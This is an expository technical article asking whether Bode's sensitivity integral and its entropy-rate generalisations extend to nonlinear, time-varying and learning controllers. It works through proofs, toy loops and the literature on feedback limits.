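# Whether control-theoretic fundamental limits extend to nonlinear and learning agents

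## Bode's sensitivity integral and the assumptions behind it

Bode's sensitivity integral is a theorem in control theory about feedback loops, in which a controller measures a system's output, computes a correction and sends it back in. Such a loop can make the system much less sensitive to outside disturbances at some frequencies, but this makes it more sensitive at others. On a logarithmic scale, the gains and losses add up to a fixed total. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it somewhere else. Hendrik Bode published the result in 1945 for electronic amplifiers. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) applies it to the X-59, a NASA supersonic aircraft that is unstable in pitch.

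The theorem covers only feedback loops in which both the system and the controller are linear and do not change over time. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) are not linear, nor are agents built on language models. Whether a similar limit applies to them depends on which of the proof's assumptions are necessary and which only simplify the algebra.

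### The loop and its sensitivity function

The plant is the system under control, such as an aircraft, a furnace, or a broomstick balanced on a palm. A disturbance is an outside signal, such as a gust of wind, that pushes the plant's output away from its target. At each step of a digital loop, the controller reads the error, which is the difference between the output and the target, and issues a correction.

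A toy loop is enough to see the effect. Let a disturbance $d_k$ add to the error at step $k$, and let the controller subtract half of the error from one step earlier:

$$e_k = d_k - 0.5\,e_{k-1}.$$

If the disturbance is a constant 1, the error settles at 2/3, so feedback has helped. If the disturbance instead flips sign at every step (+1, −1, +1 and so on), the correction arrives one step late, after the disturbance has reversed, and so pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. The error ends up alternating between +2 and −2, twice as large as it would be with no controller.

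The magnitude of the sensitivity function, $|S|$, is the factor by which the loop shrinks or amplifies a disturbance at each frequency $\omega$. Johansson, in *Control Theory and Practice*, describes $S$ as the response with feedback divided by the response without it. Frequency runs from $\omega = 0$, a constant signal, to $\omega = \pi$, a signal that flips sign at every step, which is the fastest variation a sampled signal can carry. In the toy loop, $|S|$ is 2/3 at $\omega = 0$ and 2 at $\omega = \pi$. In general, $S = 1/(1+L)$, where the open loop $L$ is the controller and plant in series, without the feedback connection.

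### An exact balance

For a discrete-time loop the theorem reads

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \ln|S(e^{i\omega})|\,d\omega \;=\; \sum_i \ln|p_i| ,$$

where the sum runs over the unstable poles of the open loop. A pole is a growth factor: left alone, a system with a pole $p$ multiplies a small deviation by $p$ at every step, so the deviation explodes if $|p| > 1$. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove the formula for any linear loop that is stable once closed and whose open loop takes at least one step to respond. If the open loop has no unstable poles the right-hand side is zero, and the geometric mean of $|S|$ over all frequencies is exactly 1. The toy loop is of this kind. It shrinks disturbances over 58% of the frequency range and amplifies them, more strongly, over the rest.

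Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give a proof that needs little more than algebra. For a linear loop, $S(z)$ is a ratio of two products. The numerator has one factor $(z - p_i)$ for each open-loop pole $p_i$, and the denominator has one factor $(z - q_i)$ for each closed-loop pole $q_i$. By a standard integral, the average of $\ln|e^{i\omega} - a|$ over all frequencies is 0 when $|a| \le 1$ and $\ln|a|$ when $|a| > 1$. Since the closed loop is stable, every $q_i$ lies inside the unit circle and contributes nothing to the average of $\ln|S(e^{i\omega})|$. The stable $p_i$ also contribute nothing, so the average equals the sum of $\ln|p_i|$ over the unstable open-loop poles.

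The controller's tuning sets the $q_i$, which have dropped out, so tuning can reshape $|S|$ but cannot change the total unless it gives the controller unstable poles. Those poles also count, as Stein (2003) points out in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, and they increase the total.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover check the result on two loops. The integral over the full circle is 0 for a stable process-control loop and 1.2566, which is $2\pi \ln 1.2214$, for a magnetic levitation system with a pole of size 1.2214. The geometric mean of $|S|$ for the levitation system is therefore 1.22 under every linear controller that stabilises the system without adding unstable poles or removing the delay.

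Their theorem as stated is slightly too broad, since it includes loops that respond within the same step. The ratio of products above has a leading coefficient of 1 only if the open loop has a delay. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) gives the general formula, which has an extra term. In the averaged form used here, that term is $-\ln|1 + L(\infty)|$, where $L(\infty)$ is the part of the open loop's response that arrives instantly. For example, if the toy controller subtracts half of the *current* error, then $e_k = d_k/1.5$. Every disturbance shrinks by a third, whatever its frequency, and the average of $\ln|S|$ is −0.41 instead of 0. Real sampled loops don't have this advantage. *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems* (Mohtadi, 1990) assumes that they have a delay of at least one step and derives the constraint from that delay.

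### The cost of a wide band

A fixed total would be harmless if a designer could spread the amplification so thinly that nobody noticed. Iglesias and Zang (2002), in *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, work out why this fails. Suppose the open loop is stable and the designer wants $|S|$ below some small $\varepsilon$ at every frequency from 0 to $\Omega$. That band contributes a negative area of at least $\Omega \cdot (-\ln\varepsilon)$. An equal positive area has to fit into the remaining width, $\pi - \Omega$, and it cannot be larger than that width times the logarithm of the peak. So

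$$\max|S| \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\Omega}{\pi-\Omega}\,(-\ln\varepsilon)\right).$$

If $|S|$ is held to one tenth ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) over the lowest quarter of the frequency range, its peak is at least 2.15. Over the lowest half, the peak is at least 10. Seron and colleagues extend the bound to plants with an unstable pole $p$, which multiplies it by $|p|^{\pi/(\pi-\Omega)}$. The table gives the smallest possible peak in each case.

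| Band where $\lvert S\rvert \le 0.1$ | Stable open loop | One pole at 1.2214 | One pole at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to π/4 | 2.15 | 2.81 | 5.43 |
| 0 to π/2 | 10 | 14.9 | 40 |
| 0 to 3π/4 | 1,000 | about 2,230 | 16,000 |

These are best cases, because a loop attains them only if $|S|$ is exactly 0.1 across the band and then jumps to a flat plateau. A controller of limited complexity can only approximate that shape.

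Continuous time has no highest frequency, so in theory the amplification can spread over an infinite range. Stein points out that physical loops respond accurately only over a finite "available bandwidth", so nearly all the amplification that offsets reduced sensitivity elsewhere has to happen inside it. This explains why short sticks are hard to balance on a hand. A shorter stick falls faster, which makes its unstable pole larger, while human reactions are good only up to about 2 Hz. Stein estimates that sensitivity climbs steeply once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

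### Seven assumptions

The classical setting contains seven assumptions that a trained agent might violate.

1. The controller is linear: twice the error produces twice the correction. Without this, the amplification at one frequency can depend on how large the disturbance is and on what else is present, and no single function $S$ describes the loop.
2. The plant is linear. The right-hand side of the theorem needs this too, because a nonlinear plant may be unstable near one operating point and stable near another, and then it has no single list of poles.
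3. Neither the plant nor the controller changes over time. A time-varying loop can turn a disturbance at one frequency into an error at a different one.
4. The controller is causal, meaning that its action depends only on what it has received so far, and there is at least one step of delay around the loop. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, notes that a controller with information about the future can control a plant with a time delay perfectly.
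5. Nothing about the disturbance reaches the controller from outside the loop. A sensor that detects a gust before it hits the wing would break this assumption.
6. The designer knows the plant. The integral itself holds for any stable linear loop, whether or not anyone knows what is in it; the knowledge goes into finding a controller that stabilises the plant in the first place. A controller that has to learn the plant while running will usually break the first and third assumptions as well, since it rewrites its own rule as data come in.
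7. The disturbance does not depend on the controller. Wind meets this condition. An opponent in a game does not, and a person in conversation with an agent probably doesn't either.

The closed loop must also be stable. This assumption can't usefully be dropped, because in an unstable loop the error grows without limit and never settles into a steady ratio to the disturbance, so there is nothing to measure.

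The seven assumptions are not equally important. Iglesias and Zang rewrite the integral in terms of entropy and conclude that Bode's original result comes from causality, not linearity. The toy loop supports this, since it was linear both with and without the delay, and removing the delay was enough to remove the waterbed effect. Schuster's lecture adds that how well anyone can control a plant is a property of the plant, and that altering it requires physical changes such as extra sensors, extra actuators or a different apparatus.

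### Measuring uncertainty in bits

A nonlinear loop may have no sensitivity function, but we can still use information theory to measure the uncertainty in its signals without reference to frequency. Four quantities are enough for this, and Okano, Hara and Ishii (2008) use three of them to analyse a feedback loop in *Characterization of a complementary sensitivity property in feedback control*. All four are in bits when the logarithms are to base 2.

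Entropy measures the uncertainty of a random quantity, $H(x) = -\sum P(x)\log_2 P(x)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. For a continuous quantity with probability density $f$, the definition becomes $h(x) = -\int f(x)\log_2 f(x)\,dx$. A number spread evenly over an interval of length 4 has an entropy of 2 bits, and one spread evenly over an interval of length ½ has −1 bit. Entropy can be negative under this definition, but only differences in entropy matter here, and doubling the spread of a quantity always adds 1 bit.

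The entropy rate of a random signal is the uncertainty about its next value, given its whole past. In a string of zeros and ones where each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, each symbol on its own is as uncertain as a fair coin flip (1 bit), but the entropy rate is only 0.47 bits per step.

Mutual information, $I(x;y) = h(x) - h(x|y)$, is the amount by which learning $y$ reduces the uncertainty about $x$. If a sensor reads a fair coin and gets it wrong one time in ten, the reading reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

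Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per step, at which a communication link can carry information reliably. A link that sends one binary digit per step and flips one in ten at random has a capacity of 0.53 bits per step. By Shannon's theorem, suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but no coding can do so above it.

In these units an unstable pole at 2 adds 1 bit per step to the right-hand side of Bode's formula, and the levitation system's pole adds 0.29.

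### Three grades of claim

The word "limit" is used for statements of very different strength. The strongest is a conservation law, an exact balance whose total is the same for every admissible controller. Bode's integral is one such law, where a controller is admissible if it satisfies the assumptions above and has no unstable poles. Stein compares the conserved quantity to dirt and the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it.

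By Stein's account, the teams designing controls for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, argued for years over what the others were doing wrong, when a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that the aircraft was barely controllable to military specifications. The integral is exact, but the calculation also needs an estimate of the available bandwidth, and the conclusion about the aircraft depends on that estimate. Stein used 40 radians per second, partly because he thought structural vibration would set in there. Grauer found that the documented vibration modes start at about 70. Using 70 in Stein's formula lowers the predicted peak sensitivity from 1.73 to 1.37, which is still above the threshold of about 1.31 for guaranteeing the usual phase margin (an allowance for timing errors in the loop).

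A one-sided bound is weaker than an exact law, because no controller can beat it but many fail to reach it. The peak values in the table are one-sided bounds, even though they follow from an exact law. Okano and colleagues' analysis also starts from an exact balance of entropies and ends in an inequality, partly because one term, the information that the output carries about the plant's starting state, can be bounded only from below. More recently, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) showed that information must flow from the sensors to the controller at least as fast as the plant's entropy would rise if control stopped, though a wasteful controller may use far more.

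The weakest grade is a design tradeoff, which appears among existing systems but which a better system might remove. Muramatsu describes one from repetitive control, a method for cancelling periodic disturbances. Existing designs that suppressed a wider band around each harmonic also amplified non-periodic disturbances or shifted the frequencies they suppressed. Muramatsu's observer avoids both problems, and with suitable settings $|S|$ never exceeds 1 at any frequency the sampled loop can represent. For one set of parameters, the integral over the full circle is −0.97, so the geometric mean of $|S|$ is 0.86. Muramatsu attributes this to the observer's use of time delays. In the discrete-time version, however, the term for instant response, $-2\pi\ln|1+L(\infty)|$, accounts for the entire −0.97. If one full step of delay is added around the loop and the loop remains stable, the integral returns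 to zero.

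## Restating the limit as an entropy balance

Control theorists extend Bode's integral to nonlinear loops by rewriting it as the difference between two entropy rates. An entropy rate is a property of a signal, so its definition doesn't depend on what kind of system produced the signal.

### Kolmogorov's lemma

Suppose a random signal $x$ enters a stable linear filter $F$ and comes out as $y$. Let $\bar h$ stand for the entropy rate. A lemma that Iglesias and Zang trace to a 1956 paper by Andrey Kolmogorov then gives

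$$\bar h(y) = \bar h(x) + \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2|F(e^{i\omega})|\,d\omega .$$

The simplest filter is an amplifier that doubles everything, so $|F| = 2$ at every frequency and the output has 1 bit per step more entropy than the input. For other filters, we can take a long block of $n$ samples and ignore effects at its ends. A Fourier transform converts the block into $n$ frequency components without changing its entropy, because the transform only rotates the coordinates. The filter multiplies the component at frequency $\omega$ by $F(e^{i\omega})$, which adds $\log_2|F(e^{i\omega})|$ bits. Summing these contributions and dividing by $n$ gives the average in the lemma.

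Now let the filter be the sensitivity function $S$, with the disturbance $d$ going in and the error $e$ coming out:

$$\bar h(e) - \bar h(d) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2|S(e^{i\omega})|\,d\omega .$$

The right-hand side is Bode's integral in bits. The left-hand side depends only on the two signals, so Iglesias and Zang use it to define the quantity when there is no transfer function. Zang and Iglesias (2003) published the idea in a journal as *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic interpretation*, which is the version later papers usually cite. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) also treats the difference in entropy rates as the right generalisation, and recovers Bode's formula from it in the linear Gaussian case.

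The toy loop $e_k = d_k - 0.5\,e_{k-1}$ shows what the left-hand side measures. If the disturbance is white noise (independent from step to step) with variance 1, the error has variance 1.33, so this controller increases the variance. But part of the error is now predictable from its own past. Given $e_{k-1}$, the term $-0.5\,e_{k-1}$ is known and only $d_k$ is uncertain, so the error has the same entropy rate as the disturbance.

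### A proof for any delayed controller

The same reasoning works when the correction is not linear. Let the loop be

$$e_k = d_k - \varphi_k(e_{k-1},\dots,e_1), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad d_k = e_k + \varphi_k(e_{k-1},\dots,e_1),$$

where $\varphi_k$ is any deterministic rule, such as a formula, a neural network or a lookup table. It includes the response of the plant as well as the controller. Assume for now that the loop starts from a known state.

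The second equation turns a list of errors into a list of disturbances. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial d_i/\partial e_j$, has zeros above the diagonal, because no disturbance depends on a later error. It has ones on the diagonal, because $e_k$ enters $d_k$ once, with coefficient 1. The derivatives of $\varphi$ all sit below the diagonal. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which here is 1. A one-to-one change of variables alters entropy by the average logarithm of the determinant's size, so

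$$h(d_1,\dots,d_n) = h(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

for every $n$ and every $\varphi$. With two steps the map is a shear of the plane, which slides each vertical line up or down by its own amount and leaves every area as it was.

The rule doesn't have to be smooth. Once the past is known, $\varphi_k$ is a known number, and adding it to $e_k$ doesn't change the entropy of $e_k$. The equality therefore holds at each step, including for controllers with switches and thresholds.

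The diagonal entries equal 1 because of the delay. If the controller can react to the current error, the diagonal entry becomes $1 + \partial\varphi_k/\partial e_k$, and the entropy can fall. The undelayed controller in the previous section had $d_k = 1.5\,e_k$, which lowers the entropy by $\log_2 1.5 = 0.58$ bits per step, the same reduction as the −0.41 found there in natural logarithms.

A controller might also choose its corrections partly at random, as many reinforcement-learning policies do. The equality still holds for any fixed set of random choices, and not knowing the choices can only add uncertainty, so $h(e) \ge h(d)$. For example, if a controller adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to a Gaussian white disturbance of variance 1, the entropy rate rises by half a bit. *Three laws of feedback systems* (Fang, 2014) gives the general formula for the increase, which equals the rate at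 which the errors provide information about the feedback signal beyond what earlier errors revealed. This rate is never negative. The result requires that the feedback signal contain no advance information about the disturbance, and a controller that gets such information from outside the loop can reach lower errors.

### The theorem for running systems

A real loop has usually been running for a long time, and nobody knows its starting state exactly. The theorem of Iglesias and Zang gives conditions under which this does not matter. They write the open loop as

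$$x_{k+1} = A(x_k) + B(x_k)\,e_k, \qquad z_k = C(x_k), \qquad e_k = d_k - z_k,$$

where $x$ holds the state of plant and controller together and $A$, $B$ and $C$ may be nonlinear. The closed loop must return to equilibrium at an exponential rate from any starting point. So must the open loop when the error is zero. In addition, $B$ must be bounded, $C$ must not change faster than some fixed multiple of the state, and the maps from $d$ to $e$ and from $e$ to $d$ must both have fading memory. Under these conditions $\bar h(e) = \bar h(d)$.

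A system has fading memory, a concept from Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua, if two inputs that nearly agree over the recent past produce nearly the same output now, however much they differed long ago. A controller that acts on a running average with declining weights has fading memory, but one that switches permanently to another mode after a single large shock does not.

Boyd and Chua proved that a polynomial in a finite window of recent inputs can approximate any such system as closely as desired. Iglesias and Zang apply the triangular argument to that polynomial. This gives an inequality between the two entropy rates, and repeating the argument for the inverse map gives the opposite inequality.

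Their proof has two gaps. They leave to future work which $A$, $B$ and $C$ guarantee fading memory. They also move from the polynomial to the true system without showing that the entropy carries over. This does not follow automatically, even when the approximation is close. For example, rounding a signal to the nearest billionth barely changes it but sends its differential entropy to minus infinity. The step-by-step proof above avoids the approximation but assumes a known start.

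The proof supports Iglesias and Zang's conclusion that the limit comes from causality and not from linearity. It doesn't assume linearity, but it does use the delay of at least one step, once, at the diagonal, so "causality" here has to include that delay.

### From bits to variance

Engineers usually care about the size of the error, not its entropy. But a lower bound on the error's entropy rate also sets a lower bound on its variance, because Gaussian white noise has the highest entropy rate, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$, of all signals with variance $\sigma^2$.

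If the disturbance is Gaussian white noise of variance 1, its entropy rate is 2.05 bits per step, and the error must have variance at least 1. This bound also follows directly from the fact that $d_k$ is independent of everything the controller has seen. The variance of $e_k$ is therefore 1 plus the variance of the correction, which is smallest when the controller does nothing.

Feedback helps when the disturbance has a pattern. Take the first-order autoregressive disturbance

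$$d_k = 0.9\,d_{k-1} + v_k,$$

where the innovation $v_k$, the part that cannot be predicted from the past, is Gaussian white noise of variance 1. The variance of $d$ is $1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$. A controller can reconstruct $d_{k-1}$ by adding its own last correction to the last error, and can then subtract $0.9\,d_{k-1}$. What remains is $v_k$, with variance 1. No delayed controller can do better, because $d$ has the same entropy rate as $v$, namely 2.05 bits per step.

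The waterbed effect still appears in this example. The controller's sensitivity function is $S(z) = 1 - 0.9z^{-1}$, whose magnitude rises from 0.1 at $\omega = 0$ to 1.9 at $\omega = \pi$. The controller suppresses disturbances over the lowest 35% of the frequency range and amplifies them over the rest. It succeeds because most of the disturbance's power is at low frequencies. At the highest frequency, the controller multiplies the disturbance's power by 3.6, but that power only rises from 0.28 to 1.

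A longer delay raises the minimum achievable variance. With two steps of delay instead of one, the controller has to predict two steps ahead, and the minimum is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. With five steps it is 3.43. The entropy balance is the same in all these cases, so a lower bound computed from it alone underestimates the minimum variance when the delay is long.

Fang's lower bound for a general disturbance is the disturbance's variance multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which equals 1 only if the disturbance is Gaussian and white. In the autoregressive example, the factor is 0.19 and the variance is 5.26, so the bound is $0.19 \times 5.26 = 1$. Fang's bound is not always achievable. For white noise of variance 1 that is uniformly distributed over an interval, the formula gives 0.70, but the direct argument above still applies and shows that no delayed controller gets below 1.

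Fang also expresses the balance in the frequency domain, using a sensitivity-like function equal to the square root of the ratio of error power to disturbance power at each frequency. This function exists for nonlinear loops as long as both signals settle into steady statistics. If the disturbance is Gaussian, the logarithm of this function, averaged over frequency, is at least zero. This average can exceed zero even when the open loop is stable, because a nonlinear controller can turn a Gaussian disturbance into a non-Gaussian error, which has more power than a Gaussian error with the same entropy.

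For example, a controller facing unit-variance Gaussian white noise might push the output up by half a unit whenever the magnitude of the last disturbance exceeded its median, and down by half a unit otherwise. The error is still white, but its variance is 1.25, so the controller amplifies every frequency. The error nevertheless has the same entropy rate as the noise. Thus the entropy balance remains a conservation law for deterministic nonlinear controllers, but the balance of logarithmic power becomes a one-sided bound.

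### Loops that change over time

The triangular proof allowed $\varphi_k$ to be a different rule at every step, so it also covers time-varying controllers. With white noise of variance 1, the error variance is at least 1 at every step. A controller therefore cannot change its gains to push the error variance below 1 for a while, even if it accepts a larger variance later.

Iglesias first developed an analogue of Bode's integral for linear loops whose coefficients change over time (*Tradeoffs in linear time-varying systems*, 2001), then applied the entropy approach to nonlinear loops (*An analogue of Bode's integral for stable nonlinear systems*, 2001).

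Stating the limit for an unstable time-varying plant requires a replacement for the unstable poles. *An analogue of Bode's sensitivity integral for continuous-time, time-varying systems* (Iglesias, 2001) provides one for plants with an exponential dichotomy, meaning that the possible motions split into some that grow exponentially and others that decay exponentially. The replacement is the long-run growth rates of the growing motions, which constrain the sensitivity on average. A longer journal paper on continuous-time loops followed in 2002.

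A discrete-time example shows why the balance should use long-run rates. Suppose a plant multiplies its state by 4 on even steps and by ½ on odd steps. Counting each step separately gives 2 bits on even steps and 0 on odd steps, an average of 1 bit per step. But the state only doubles every two steps, so the correct rate is half a bit per step.

### The limit as an estimation problem

The growth rate of the plant appears in the entropy of the error. Yu and Mehta (2010) argue in *Bode-Like Fundamental Performance Limitations in Control of Nonlinear Systems* that this limitation comes from estimation, not from the task of stabilising the plant. Yu, Mehta and Meyn work this out for linear plants with Gaussian disturbances in an earlier paper, *Belief Propagation in Feedback Systems*.

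Take a plant with one unstable pole at 2:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, \qquad e_k = x_k + d_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the controller's action, chosen from the errors so far, and $d_k$ is Gaussian white noise of variance 1. Imagine an observer who sees every error and knows the controller's rule. Let $P$ be the variance of the observer's uncertainty about $x_k$ just before $e_k$ arrives. Reading $e_k$ reduces this to $P/(P+1)$. The plant then doubles the state, which multiplies the variance by 4. In the long run the two effects cancel:

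$$P = \frac{4P}{P+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = 3.$$

The observer's uncertainty about the next error therefore has variance $3 + 1 = 4$, compared with 1 from the disturbance alone. The difference is $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, which equals Bode's total for a pole at 2. Because the observer knows $u_k$ and can subtract it, better control can change the predicted value of $x$ but cannot reduce the uncertainty around it.

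Yu and colleagues prove the same result for any number of unstable poles, using the equations of the Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for such plants. (The formula in their theorem omits a logarithm that appears in the proof.) Stable parts of the plant add nothing, because the observer eventually learns their state perfectly.

The calculation also shows why Iglesias and Zang need a stable open loop. If the observer knows the starting state exactly, then $P$ starts at 0 and stays there, and the entropies of error and disturbance are equal, as the triangular proof requires. But if the starting variance is even one millionth, the unstable plant multiplies it nearly fourfold at each step, and it is close to 3 after 13 steps. In a stable open loop, the effect of uncertainty about the starting state would die out.

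For nonlinear plants, Yu and Mehta treat the loop as a hidden Markov model, in which an observer updates a probability distribution over an unseen state. The entropy rate of the output is then the observer's uncertainty about the next output, averaged over the distributions that occur in the long run. A mean and a variance fully describe each distribution in the linear Gaussian case, but the distributions can take any shape in a nonlinear loop. Yu and Mehta obtain explicit bounds only in certain cases, which *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (2022) describes as contractive systems, meaning that nearby trajectories move closer together over time.

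The controller still has to stabilise the loop. Yu and Mehta argue that the size of the penalty depends on how well an observer of the error could predict it.

### Unstable nonlinear loops

Iglesias and Zang also tried to compute the entropy difference for nonlinear loops that are unstable when open. They split the map from disturbance to error into an inner factor, which preserves the total energy of any signal passing through it, and an outer factor, which has a stable inverse.

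In the linear case the method works completely. A controller that cancels the state of the plant above as quickly as possible gives $S(z) = 1 - 2z^{-1}$, which factors as

$$1 - 2z^{-1} = \frac{1-2z^{-1}}{2-z^{-1}}\,\bigl(2 - z^{-1}\bigr).$$

The fraction is the inner factor. Its magnitude is 1 at every frequency, so by Kolmogorov's lemma it does not change the entropy rate. The outer factor multiplies each new input by 2, so the triangular map has 2s on its diagonal and the entropy rate increases by 1 bit per step.

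For a nonlinear loop, the diagonal entries of the outer factor depend on the state. With one input and one output, they are $\sqrt{Z(x)}$, where $Z(x) = 1 + B(x)^2\,V''$ and $V$ is a storage function, which measures the energy stored in the system. The outer factor changes the entropy rate by the long-run average of $\tfrac12\log_2 Z(x)$. Iglesias and Zang show that this average is positive if $V$ is quadratic. In the linear example, $V$ is quadratic and $Z$ is always 4, so the change is again 1 bit.

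Iglesias and Zang left two steps unproven. The formula for the outer factor requires that factor to have fading memory, which they expect whenever the whole loop has fading memory. They also conjecture that the inner factor leaves the entropy rate unchanged, as it does in linear loops.

The conjecture about the inner factor is not obvious, because a map can preserve energy without preserving volume, and entropy depends on volume. For example, a map of the plane can keep every point at its distance from the origin but bunch the points towards certain directions. This preserves energy but lowers entropy. An inner factor must also be causal, which may rule out such maps, but a proof would have to show that. The paper therefore gives no complete formula for unstable nonlinear loops. Later work on linear plants instead derived a lower bound on the entropy of the error that holds for any causal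 controller.

### Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy

The discussion so far has used the form of Shannon's entropy for continuous quantities, usually called differential entropy. The literature on feedback also uses Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, or metric entropy, which measures how chaotic a dynamical system is. Dividing the possible states into a finite number of cells and recording which cell the system visits at each step gives a sequence with a Shannon entropy rate. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the least upper bound of this rate over all ways of choosing the cells.

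Bode's total and Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy are easy to confuse because they often have the same value. A plant with a pole at 2 contributes 1 bit per step to Bode's total, and a chaotic system that doubles small deviations each step typically has a Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy of 1 bit per step. In *Markov Chains, Entropy, and Fundamental Limitations in Nonlinear Stabilization*, Mehta, Vaidya and Banaszuk set out to connect the two for a plant with one state variable, and they distinguish both from topological entropy, a third measure that uses no probabilities.

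Doubling the amplitude of a signal adds 1 bit per step to its differential entropy rate but leaves its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy unchanged, so Kolmogorov's lemma about filters does not hold for Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Gaussian white noise of variance 1 has a differential entropy rate of 2.05 bits but an infinite Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, because the entropy measured with a partition grows without bound as its cells get finer.

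A chaotic disturbance shows the practical consequences. Let

$$d_{k+1} = 2d_k^2 - 1,$$

starting from a random value between −1 and 1. In the long run this signal has a flat spectrum, so to a linear controller it looks like white noise. Its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is 1 bit per step. Its differential entropy rate is minus infinity, because each value determines the next one exactly. A nonlinear controller that knows the rule can reconstruct $d_k$ from the error and its own last correction, compute $d_{k+1}$, and cancel it. From the second step on, the error is zero. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy has dropped from 1 bit to 0, while the difference between the two differential entropy rates is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined.

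This does not contradict the theorems about chaotic disturbances, because the example does not meet their conditions. *Chaotic Disturbance Rejection and Bode Limitation* (Jonckheere and Wu, 1992) shows that linear, time-invariant feedback cannot reduce the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy if the open loop is stable. The controller in the example is nonlinear, and it contains a copy of the chaotic rule, which makes the open loop unstable. *Chaotic disturbance rejection a Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy approach* (Jonckheere, Hammad and Wu, 1993) replaces these conditions with others, including that the closed loop be stable and minimum phase (its inverse must also be stable). The example is not minimum phase, since recovering the disturbance from the error means running the chaotic rule.

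Both papers derive the result for Shannon entropy from Bode's limitation and state it separately from the result for Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Thirty years later, *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang, 2022) still states the two results separately, and requires a stable open loop only for the one about Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy.

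## Allowing any causal controller and a limited feedback channel

If the plant is linear but unstable, an inequality can replace the formula that Iglesias and Zang left incomplete. In *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, Martins and Dahleh (2008) allow any causal controller, including nonlinear, time-varying, randomised and digital ones. They prove that feedback cannot reduce the entropy that outside sources put into the loop. The derivation below follows their earlier conference paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*.

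### The entropy inequality

Let the disturbance and the correction enter the plant together:

$$e_k = d_k + u_k, \qquad x_{k+1} = A x_k + b\,e_k .$$

The error $e_k$ is the part of the disturbance that the correction $u_k$ does not cancel, and it drives the plant. The controller reads the plant's output, which at step $k$ depends only on the starting state and on errors up to step $k-1$. The controller may also make random choices. The starting state $x_1$ is random with finite entropy, and the disturbance is independent of both $x_1$ and the controller's random choices.

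Write $d^n$ for the list $d_1,\dots,d_n$, and likewise for the other signals. Then

$$h(d_k|d^{k-1}) = h(d_k|d^{k-1},u^k,x_1) = h(e_k|e^{k-1},u^k,x_1) \le h(e_k|e^{k-1},x_1).$$

The first equality holds because the corrections and the starting state contain no advance information about $d_k$. The second holds because adding a known correction to $d_k$ leaves its uncertainty unchanged. The inequality holds because an observer who is no longer told the corrections cannot become more certain. Summing over $n$ steps gives $h(d^n) \le h(e^n|x_1)$, and by the definition of mutual information

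$$h(e^n) \ge h(d^n) + I(x_1;e^n).$$

The argument does not use the entropy of $u_k$, so a digital controller may choose its corrections from a finite list. If the controller is deterministic and its sensor is noiseless, the starting state and past errors determine every correction, and the inequality becomes an equality. If the starting state is also known, the last term is zero and we recover the triangular-map result of the previous section.

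### The information that stability requires

Stability forces the term $I(x_1;e^n)$ to grow. Take a plant with one state variable, $x_{k+1} = \lambda x_k + e_k$ with $|\lambda|>1$. After $n$ steps,

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda^n\,(x_1 - \hat x_1), \qquad \hat x_1 = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{-k}e_k .$$

Anyone who has the list of errors can compute $\hat x_1$ and use it as an estimate of the starting state. The estimate misses by $\lambda^{-n}x_{n+1}$. If the loop is stable, in the sense that the mean square of the state never exceeds some number $M$, the miss has a variance of at most $M/\lambda^{2n}$. A Gaussian has the most entropy for a given variance, so

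$$I(x_1;e^n) \ge h(x_1) - h(x_1-\hat x_1) \ge h(x_1) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e M) + n\log_2|\lambda| .$$

After division by $n$, the first two terms vanish in the long run. With several unstable eigenvalues of $A$ (the unstable poles of the plant) the same argument uses the determinant of the unstable part, and the logarithms add up:

$$\bar h(e) - \bar h(d) \;\ge\; \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i| .$$

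For $\lambda = 2$, the errors reveal about one more binary digit of the starting state at every step. An observer can work out that state from the errors under any controller that stabilizes the plant, even if the controller wasn't designed to find it.

Derpich, Müller and Østergaard (2015), in *The Entropy Gain of Linear Time-Invariant Filters and Some of its Implications*, explain geometrically why the starting state must be uncertain. Their example is a filter that outputs each input plus twice the previous one. Over three steps, it scales space by factors of 0.19, 1.90 and 2.71 in three perpendicular directions. The product is 1, so volume and entropy stay the same. Over more steps, the smallest factor roughly halves each time. A little extra randomness, such as an unknown starting state, adds spread in the direction that shrinks, and entropy then grows by about 1 bit per step. Derpich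 and colleagues also show that, under very general conditions, the information about the starting state equals the sum of $\log_2|\lambda_i|$, whereas the argument above shows only that it is at least that sum.

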